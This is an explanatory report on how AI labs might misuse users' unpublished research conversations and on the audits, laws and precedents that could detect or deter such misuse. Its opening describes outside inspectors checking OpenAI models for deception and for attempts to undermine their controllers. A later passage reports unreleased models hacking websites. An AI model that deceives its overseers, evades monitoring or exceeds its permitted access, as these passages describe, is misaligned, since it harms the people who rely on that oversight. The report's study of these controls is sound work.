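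Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of the announcement. Depending on the assessment, the inspectors may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the people responsible. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the people controlling them.

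Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions most clearly. Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks of access from early December to review tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

OpenAI can ask both Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information from their reports, and both may explain how the removals affected their conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms give the inspectors more freedom than some earlier agreements did. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text.

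Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the programme falls well short of this. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that no inspector can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that inspectors can ask to speak to people the company has not approved in advance.

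For users worried about their conversations, what the inspections cover matters more than these restrictions. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, and none of the four groups has announced plans to check how the company uses customers' data. Some may see training data, but they will be looking for signs that models misbehave. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the one that solved Navier–Stokes. A similar rule in a data inspection would prevent inspectors from publishing results about the model at the centre of that dispute.

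Ordinary security audits are closer to the subject but usually less specific. The State of AI, a website about the industry, describes audit reports that list the scope, the period covered, the procedures and any exceptions. An accredited outside body issues certificates for ISO 27001, a common security standard. Such an audit might confirm that the company restricts who can open stored conversations, but it would not normally search a training dataset for a chemist's draft. A company can also pass while training on conversations if its terms allow it.

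An inspector with access to the training data could run a much stronger test with planted text than an outsider could. Suppose the inspector secretly sends 300 marked conversations from accounts that have opted out, waits for the provider to assemble its next dataset, and searches it for the marks. If the provider were wrongly including 1% of opted-out conversations, the inspector would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The test wouldn't depend on the model memorising the text, which is the main weakness of running it from outside. To catch rewritten conversations, the inspector would also need records of the source of each piece of synthetic data.

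### Which routes each method covers

For each method, the table shows which of the five routes from a conversation to a benefit the method could rule out if it worked as intended.

| Method | A person reads it | A model looks it up | Training | Rewriting into new data | Aggregate analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated training records | No | No | Yes, if the conversation came later | Yes, if the conversation came later | No |
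| Dataset commitment | No | No | Exact copies in the declared data | No | No |
| Proof of training data | No | No | Large undeclared additions | Only with records of origin | No |
| Retraining comparison | No | No | Measures the effect | Measures the effect, if the new data is removed too | No |
| Attested hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the program exports nothing | Yes, if the program exports nothing | Only if it exports no labels |
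| Zero data retention | Later reading, by promise | By promise | By promise | By promise | Not necessarily |
| Local open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inspector with full access | Can check access logs | Can check agents' logs | Can search datasets | Can trace sources | Can check internal reports |

To answer Buckmaster's question after the fact, a provider could use only the first four methods and an inspector. Attested hardware and local models protect a conversation only if someone chooses them before sending the draft.

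### Secrecy, cost and abuse

Providers have good reasons not to open their datasets to outsiders. Competitors could learn how they select and prepare training data, and users could be harmed if inspectors read their conversations. A dataset commitment avoids most of these problems because it reveals only hashes. For fuller checks, Choi and colleagues suggest a secure computer cluster, disconnected from outside networks, that both the provider and the verifier trust. Confidentiality is therefore a weaker argument against letting an inspector search the data than against publishing it.

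Providers can also reasonably want time to fix problems before anyone publicises them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI included this in the principles for outside assessors it set out in September. A fixed deadline would give the provider that time without letting it delay an unwelcome finding indefinitely.

The cost depends on the method. Hashing a billion records costs little compared with training a large model. If Liu and Sharma's system added 19% to the cost of a $100 million training run, it would add $19 million, and nobody has yet shown that it works at that scale. A provider could reserve the expensive checks for serious disputes if it had kept the records they require. Careful providers might accept some expense because the checks would finally distinguish them from careless ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends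 that independent teams try to fool the checks, for example by faking attestations.

The most difficult objection to encryption is that a provider that cannot read conversations may miss abuse, such as someone planning an attack or using the model to break into computers. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI announced plans for encryption that would keep messages private even from the company. Under this plan, automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious cases could reach a small team of vetted reviewers.

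The same approach could work inside attested hardware, with a program that checks each conversation and exports only an alert. But an alert has to contain enough for a reviewer to act on, so some users' text would still leave the protected machine. Auditors would need to see the rules that trigger alerts and how often alerts occur. If the program flagged one conversation in 100,000, there would be about a 0.2% chance that a person would see any of a researcher's 200 ordinary conversations. If it flagged one in 100, the chance would be 87%, and the encryption would give that researcher very little privacy.

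## Rules proposed to correct the imbalance

A provider has an incentive to misuse a conversation when its gain exceeds what it would lose if the misuse were proven, multiplied by the chance of proof. Rules can change any of these three. Consent requirements and barriers between departments reduce what a provider can gain. Disclosure laws and audits raise the chance of proof, while lawsuits, fines and orders to delete models raise the loss. Many such rules already exist, but legislators wrote few of them with unpublished research in mind.

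### Consent by default

The simplest proposal is to reverse the usual setting, so that a provider trains on a conversation only if the user has agreed. King and colleagues at Stanford, who compared six companies' policies, favour this. Providers have mostly moved towards training by default, as GitHub did in April 2026. OpenAI published a policy agenda in June, and none of the headings in its contents list mentions users' data (OpenAI, 2026).

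European law does not generally require an opt-in either. In a December 2024 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that a company may sometimes train on personal data without consent, if it has a legitimate interest that people's rights do not outweigh.

An opt-in rule might hurt providers less than they fear. A company with 100 million users would still have five million to learn from if only 5% agreed. But the specialists whose corrections it most wants would be the least likely to agree.

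The main benefit of an opt-in rule is that nobody would give permission by overlooking a pop-up. An honest provider would train only on conversations from users who had agreed to it. A dishonest one could train without permission as easily as it could ignore an opt-out, and users would be no better able to prove it.

A narrower rule, a purpose limit, would let the provider use conversations to answer users, detect abuse and fix faults, but not to compete with the people who wrote them. Finance and online retail have similar rules.

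### Brokers who trade ahead of their clients

A stockbroker who receives a large order to buy a stock knows that the price may soon rise, and could profit by buying some first. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, prohibits this in *5320. Prohibition Against Trading Ahead of Customer Orders*.

Suppose a client orders 500 shares at up to $20 each, and the firm holds the order without filling it. If the firm then buys 300 shares for itself at $19.95, it must immediately fill 300 shares of the client's order at $19.95 or better. The client doesn't have to show that the firm meant to exploit the order, because the rule depends only on the order, the trade and the two prices.

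One exception lets a firm's own traders keep trading if they don't know about the order. The firm must have an effective information barrier, meaning rules and access controls that keep one part of a company from using what another part learns from clients. It must give each barrier a unique identifier. If the traders behind the barrier are its market-makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell, the firm must also explain the arrangement to customers in writing every year.

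BrokeAndBroker's *FINRA Stuffs Stifel's Trading Ahead Exemptions* describes a firm that misjudged this exception. The brokerage Stifel settled with FINRA over 18 instances in 2014 in which it traded ahead of 12 customer orders. Stifel had relied on the exception, but FINRA did not accept that the firm had met its terms. FINRA could count the instances because orders and trades leave timed records, but there is no comparable record when a model becomes slightly more inclined to try one method.

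FINRA's rule on consent also differs from practice in AI because it protects small investors by default. A firm may treat a customer's silence as consent only if the customer is an institution or the order is for at least 10,000 shares and worth at least $100,000, and only after clear written disclosure. AI providers usually exclude businesses from training by default and include individuals unless they object. A mathematician with a personal account therefore gets weaker protection than a business, despite having less time and legal help to review the terms.

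### Amazon's promise to its sellers

Amazon is a closer precedent, because it runs a marketplace and also competes with the other sellers on it. In July 2019, the EU opened an investigation into whether Amazon used those sellers' private data to compete with them, including data on sales, revenues, shipments and visits to product pages (European Commission, *Commission accepts commitments by Amazon barring it from using marketplace seller data*, 2022).

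The European Commission (2023) described in detail how this worked. Automated tools made most of Amazon's retail decisions, such as which products to start selling and how to price them, and sellers' data flowed directly into those tools. Amazon usually combined the data before using it, but could do so at any level of detail, down to a single product on a single day. Its internal policy told employees to use confidential information only when their jobs required it, but every employee in the retail and marketplace businesses technically had access to the central system containing individual sellers' data.

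These findings were preliminary, and the Commission never reached a final decision on whether Amazon had broken the law, because Amazon settled the case in December 2022 by making legally binding commitments. Under them, neither Amazon's employees nor its algorithms may use non-public seller data, individual or aggregate, for its own retail business. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, compared the result to a "data silo" in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Vestager on the decision to make binding commitments*. An independent trustee monitors compliance, and sellers can complain.

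The data commitment lasts five years, so it still applied in late 2026. According to EUbusiness, the Commission can fine Amazon up to 10% of its annual turnover for a breach without having to show that Amazon broke competition law. This makes a case easier to prove and increases Amazon's potential loss. BEUC, the European consumers' federation, welcomed the settlement in *Commission antitrust decision obliges Amazon to give consumers more choice* (2022).

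Similar terms would cover several practices that AI providers' promises often leave out. A ban on using aggregate data would stop a lab from listing the open problems its customers were close to solving and choosing its own targets from that list. A trustee could look for breaches that no customer would notice. But the Commission took more than three years to reach the settlement, and its case depended on Amazon's dominance in particular national markets. A regulator would have to show that an AI provider was similarly dominant, even though researchers can choose among several providers.

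### The EU's rule for the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Markets Act, passed in 2022, removes the need to prove dominance. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that the Commission designates for particular services. Under Article 6(2), a gatekeeper may not use non-public data to compete with the business users who provided or generated it. The ban covers aggregate data and anything the gatekeeper can infer from the users' activity, such as their customers' clicks and searches. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

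The wording describes a researcher's worry almost exactly, but the scope does not match it. By the end of 2024 the Commission had designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The list of eligible services includes search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but does not name AI models. A chatbot might count as a virtual assistant, though the definition was not written to cover systems that prove theorems.

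The law also protects only business users, who use a platform to supply goods or services to others. A company selling an app through an AI provider's store would probably qualify, but a chemist asking the same provider about a catalyst probably would not, because the chemist isn't supplying anything through it.

Extending Article 6(2) to AI providers and their professional users would therefore require a change in the law or a broad reading of it. The rule makes misuse easier to punish because nobody has to prove harm to competition, but the Commission would still have to find out what the provider had done.

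### Where a barrier inside an AI lab would fail

A lab could copy most of a broker's barrier by locking its researchers out of stored conversations, stopping its agents from searching them, and logging every attempt. Anthropic says that its biology team already cannot access users' transcripts. An inspector should test such a claim by trying to open the files, because Amazon had a written policy but almost no technical limits on access.

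Even strict separation of staff, like that between two trading desks, would not solve the problem of training, because a lab may use one model both to serve customers and to look for discoveries. If that model was trained on customers' conversations, what it learned from them is available for the lab's own research.

To close this gap, the lab would need a separate model for its own research. If it kept conversations out of pretraining, it could pretrain once and then run the later stages twice, once with customers' data and once without. In a hypothetical case where a model costs $100 million and the later stages account for a tenth of that, the second version would add about $10 million. The added expense would be small relative to the total, and an inspector could check the separation.

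A less restrictive version would let the lab train its research model on conversations only once they were more than three years old. By then, most users would have published their work or abandoned it, but the rule would not protect projects that take longer.

### What disclosure laws reveal

Two laws already require companies to publish information about their training data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the data they trained on, though they have until August 2027 for models released before then. The official template's section on user data requires developers to state whether they trained on users' interactions with the model or on data from their other products and services. Another section covers synthetic data.

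The Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand fuller technical documentation, including where the training data came from and how the developer selected it. Authors' and publishers' organisations complained in 2025 that the public summary was too vague to help them enforce their rights. AI companies have resisted giving detail because it could reveal how they build their datasets.

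California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to the public in the state to describe their training datasets, including the sources, whether they contain personal information and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers must also say when they collected the data and when they first used it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

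The dates are the most useful part for a researcher, because they could rule out training on a recent conversation. Apart from that, both laws require developers to describe only whole datasets. A developer that truthfully ticks "yes" for user interactions has told the chemist only that it trained on at least one user's interactions, which its privacy policy already allowed.

| | What the developer discloses | Does it cover a model used only in-house? | Could it show whether one draft was used? |
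|---|---|---|---|
| EU training summary | Whether it trained on users' interactions | Generally not until release | No, unless the answer is that it used none |
| California's AB 2013 | Sources, collection period and dates of first use | No | Only if the dates rule it out |
| Mathematicians' requests, September 2026 | Model, prompts, time, cost and how it came to attempt the problem | Yes, if it announces a result | No, but it could show whether people steered the model |

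Both laws apply mainly to models that a company makes available to others, but OpenAI found its Navier–Stokes proof with an internal model. A lab could use its best model for its own discoveries for months before it had to publish anything about the training data.

### What mathematicians asked for in 2026

Mathematicians tried to fill this gap with the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer. The group formed after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board, and they decided to stay independent and unpaid. AGMAI acknowledges that it has no power over any company's decisions.

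By then OpenAI had a backlog of results. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the model OpenAI began training on August 28 had solved more than 100 long-standing problems by September 21. The group asked mathematicians how a lab should release such work, and over 600 replied.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that, for each result, a lab publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. The lab should also document how it came to use AI on that problem. When it releases many results together, it should explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones its models failed to solve. The group's first request was that labs stop testing advanced problems on models nobody else can use.

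An account of how a lab chose a problem would help in disputes like Buckmaster's, where either a rumour or a customer's drafts could explain the choice. AGMAI also proposes that labs search the literature for related ideas and cite whoever introduced them, even if the model found them independently. This rule is valuable because it doesn't require proof of where an idea came from. But it protects only ideas in the literature, so it would not cover a draft that its author had shown only to a chatbot.

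OpenAI released over 700 files on October 6. The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused the company of ignoring the advisory group's central premise and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Because a boycott needs no evidence of misuse, it can penalize a company when a court could not, even if no misuse occurred.

Another response is to place less value on being the first to prove a result. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) records the conclusions of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry who met in October. They want the profession to make this change and to credit independent proofs and partial progress even when AI-generated work overlaps with them. If departments did this, a young mathematician would lose less when an AI lab published first, and the lab might gain less prestige.

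The same report suggests that departments consider letting job applicants leave future plans out of their research statements, which normally describe what they intend to work on next. The report presents this as a transitional measure, but it would also let applicants keep their best ideas to themselves. InternetUA describes a wider fear that open research will suffer if a lab can see a promising direction and spend tens of millions of dollars to finish the work before the people who found it. Secrecy protects researchers from every kind of competitor, but it also prevents colleagues from building on their ideas.

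### Making the provider explain a close match

A stronger proposal would require a provider to show where a result came from if it closely resembles a user's unpublished work. Thom and Woit have asked OpenAI to do parts of this voluntarily. If it were a legal duty, the user would first produce a dated export showing that the provider received the draft, and an independent expert would confirm that the result shares unpublished details with the draft. The provider would then have, say, 60 days to give the expert the date of its newest training conversations, the relevant prompts and logs, and the results of a search of its datasets. If the provider had not kept adequate records, a court could presume that it used the draft.

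Patent law has had a similar rule for decades, for much the same reason. A company that patents a manufacturing process can't see inside a rival's factory. Under US law, a court may presume that the rival used the patented process if that is substantially likely and the patent owner has made a reasonable effort to find out but failed. The rival then has to prove that it used another process. TRIPS, the international agreement on intellectual property, contains a similar provision and requires courts to consider the rival's interest in protecting its trade secrets when it presents evidence.

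Legislators in the US and France have proposed making it easier to prove that an AI developer used a copyrighted work. The TRAIN Act, a US bill that Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records if they believed in good faith that it had used their work. A developer that refused would be presumed to have copied the work. A bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025 would presume that a protected work had been used if there was some sign that made this plausible. Both bills concern copyright, which protects the wording of a mathematical proof but not the idea behind it.

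The duty could considerably reduce the loss needed to deter a provider. At the 0.5% chance of proof in the earlier example, the loss would have to exceed $1.35 billion to outweigh a gain of $6.75 million. If the duty let outsiders prove one suspected case in three instead of one in twenty, the chance of proof would rise to 3.3%, and a loss of about $200 million would be enough.

False alarms are the main cost. In the earlier set of 1,000 hypothetical cases, conversations contributed to 50 results, and 220 results closely resembled a user's work. If every resemblance led to a $50,000 inquiry, the inquiries would cost $11 million and find 30 of the 50, at about $367,000 each. The duty could instead apply only when several unpublished choices matched. If that happened in 20 of the 50 cases and 38 of the other 950, the cost would fall to $2.9 million, or $145,000 for each case found, but 30 of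 the 50 would be missed.

Users could also abuse the duty by discussing every famous problem with a model and waiting for it to solve one. Requiring a match on specific unpublished details would discourage that. An expert's finding would also clear an innocent provider more convincingly than its own denial.

The duty to explain suspicious results would work only if there were a suspicious result to notice. A provider that used a draft to improve its model generally, or to choose a research direction it never announced, would not produce one.

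### Auditors and employees

An audit doesn't require a suspicious result first, and EU data protection law already gives some customers the right to one. When an organisation hires a company to process personal data on its behalf, the contract must let the organisation inspect that processing or send an auditor. A university with a business account may have this right, though providers usually prefer to hand over a general audit report. Someone with a consumer account has no such contract. An audit right for researchers would need to cover more than personal data. Otherwise, a provider could remove the author's name and refuse to let anyone look for the proof.

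Record-keeping rules would make both audits and explanations possible. FINRA requires firms that rely on one of its exceptions to keep records that let FINRA reconstruct the relevant orders accurately and in sequence. An equivalent rule for AI would require a provider to keep its datasets, or cryptographic records of them, and to track which synthetic data came from which conversations. The expense would fall mostly on companies that don't already keep such records.

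An employee may know about misuse that no outsider suspects. EU law protects workers who report breaches of data protection rules, and California protects those who report suspected violations of the law to the authorities. A US trade secrets law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. That immunity matters because the evidence might be the company's own training records. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers specifically.

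Whistleblower laws do not help when the terms permit training. An employee who sees the company train on a customer's proof may think it wrong, but if the customer formally consented, the employee has no violation to report. The laws also do not help when an automated process used the proof and nobody knows.

### What the FTC can do

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including broken privacy promises. In a January 2024 post, its staff warned AI companies that this covers promises not to train on customers' data. In a second post, in February, they said that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it adopts more permissive data practices and tells people only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms.

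That position has a precedent in the FTC's 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The FTC accused the company of renting out customers' information after promising not to, and of then applying a revised policy to data it had already collected. Anthropic's change of terms in 2025 was much more open, because users saw a notice and had to choose. The complaint there is about the pre-selected answer rather than secrecy.

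The FTC's most severe remedy is to make a company delete models built with improperly obtained data. Everalbum, a photo storage company, told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but for many users it was on by default. The company also used their photos to develop face recognition technology for business customers. A 2021 settlement required it to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those photos. In 2023, the FTC settled with Ring, Amazon's home camera company, over employees' access to private videos and the use of videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring had to delete models derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

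A comparable order against a leading AI company could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a court might find it disproportionate if the company had wrongly used only one mathematician's sessions. The order would also be weaker if the company had retired the model before the case ended, as it might have. To have much effect, the order would have to cover later models trained on the first one's output, and any reward model or synthetic data derived from the conversations.

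A company may lose little money the first time someone proves that it broke a promise, apart from what it loses in customers and reputation. A 2021 Supreme Court decision limited the FTC's ability to recover money from companies in court, and a first deception case often ends in an order about future conduct. Breaking that order can cost more than $50,000 per violation.

The FTC is now investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies in the 2026 disputes. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and that the investigation concerns possible consumer protection violations. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) describes demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26, the FTC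 also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

The FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly focus on incidents such as unreleased models hacking websites, not on training with conversations, so they aren't evidence that the companies misused conversations. But the FTC could use the same powers to ask which conversations entered which models, and compare the answers with the privacy policies it has requested. Unlike a customer, it doesn't need to identify a stolen idea first. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

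### Suing over a secret or a broken promise

A researcher could also sue under US trade secrets law, which protects scientific and technical information that has economic value because it is secret, if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Damages can include the defendant's gains, and a court can triple the total for wilful misuse.

A user who left training switched on would struggle to meet these conditions. The provider could argue that the user consented, or that the user didn't take reasonable steps to protect the secret because they pasted it into such an account. A business contract that forbids training would make the claim much stronger. The user would also have to show that the information had economic value, which is easier for a chemical catalyst than for a mathematical lemma.

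Independent discovery is a complete defence, so the dispute would still depend on how much a similarity proves. Courts can infer misuse when a company had access to a secret and then produced something similar, but a civil claimant must show that misuse is more likely than not. If the probability of misuse was 5% before considering the evidence, that evidence would have to be more than 19 times as likely if the provider had used the conversation as if it had not. In the earlier example, the uncommon approach was only 3 times as likely.

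A claim for breach of contract avoids the question of economic value, but individual users could recover very little. OpenAI's US consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous year, whichever was greater. A customer paying $200 a month could therefore recover at most $2,400. A large university could negotiate a fixed payment for any breach, whether or not it could prove harm. It would still have to prove the breach, so the payment works best alongside a right to inspect the provider's records.

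### Duties on the professional

Some professions put the responsibility on the person who shares the information. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, warns that a generative AI tool that learns from its users could reveal one client's information to others. A lawyer must get the client's informed consent before entering that information into such a tool, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers should also read the tool's terms and privacy policy, or consult someone who has.

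The opinion interprets model rules, and each state decides which rules bind its own lawyers. The risk is practical as well as ethical. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because Anthropic's policy allowed the company to collect them and train on them.

Scientists have narrower duties of this kind. Since 2023, the US National Institutes of Health has barred its peer reviewers from uploading grant applications to generative AI tools. The applicant never chose to share the work with an AI provider and might never learn that a reviewer had done so. Other confidentiality agreements can also prohibit such uploads, and Research POP notes that material covered by one may be unsuitable for any outside service.

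These confidentiality duties work even when misuse is invisible, because a provider can't learn from a draft it never receives. But they require professionals to give up a useful tool or pay for a safer version, and they don't change the provider's conduct. They also protect clients and applicants better than they protect researchers, who have no duty to keep their own ideas secret.

### The case for some access

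A ban on all access to conversations would harm users too, because providers would miss abuse and find it harder to discover that a model had begun giving dangerous advice. Amazon's settlement avoids this problem by restricting only the use of sellers' data for Amazon's retail business. A rule for AI labs could likewise allow a safety team to read a flagged conversation but forbid the team to pass on the science in it.

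Users also benefit from one another's data. Suppose a million people use a model, and training on one person's routine conversations makes it worth one cent a year more to each of them, or $10,000 a year in total. If sharing costs that person $50 in lost privacy and risk, users as a group still gain, but the person who shares gains only a cent a year and so has good reason to refuse. If everyone refuses, the model improves more slowly for all. This is a reasonable argument for training on ordinary conversations by default, with an easy way to opt out.

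The argument fails for a conversation that contains an unpublished discovery. If losing the discovery would cost its author $500,000 and sharing the conversation creates a 10% risk of that, the expected cost is $50,000, five times the benefit to everyone else. A provider could let users mark a project as unpublished research and exclude it from training, human review and aggregate analysis, except for safety checks. Researchers willing to share could do so after the paper was published, when they could no longer lose the discovery but the corrections and failed attempts would still be useful for training.
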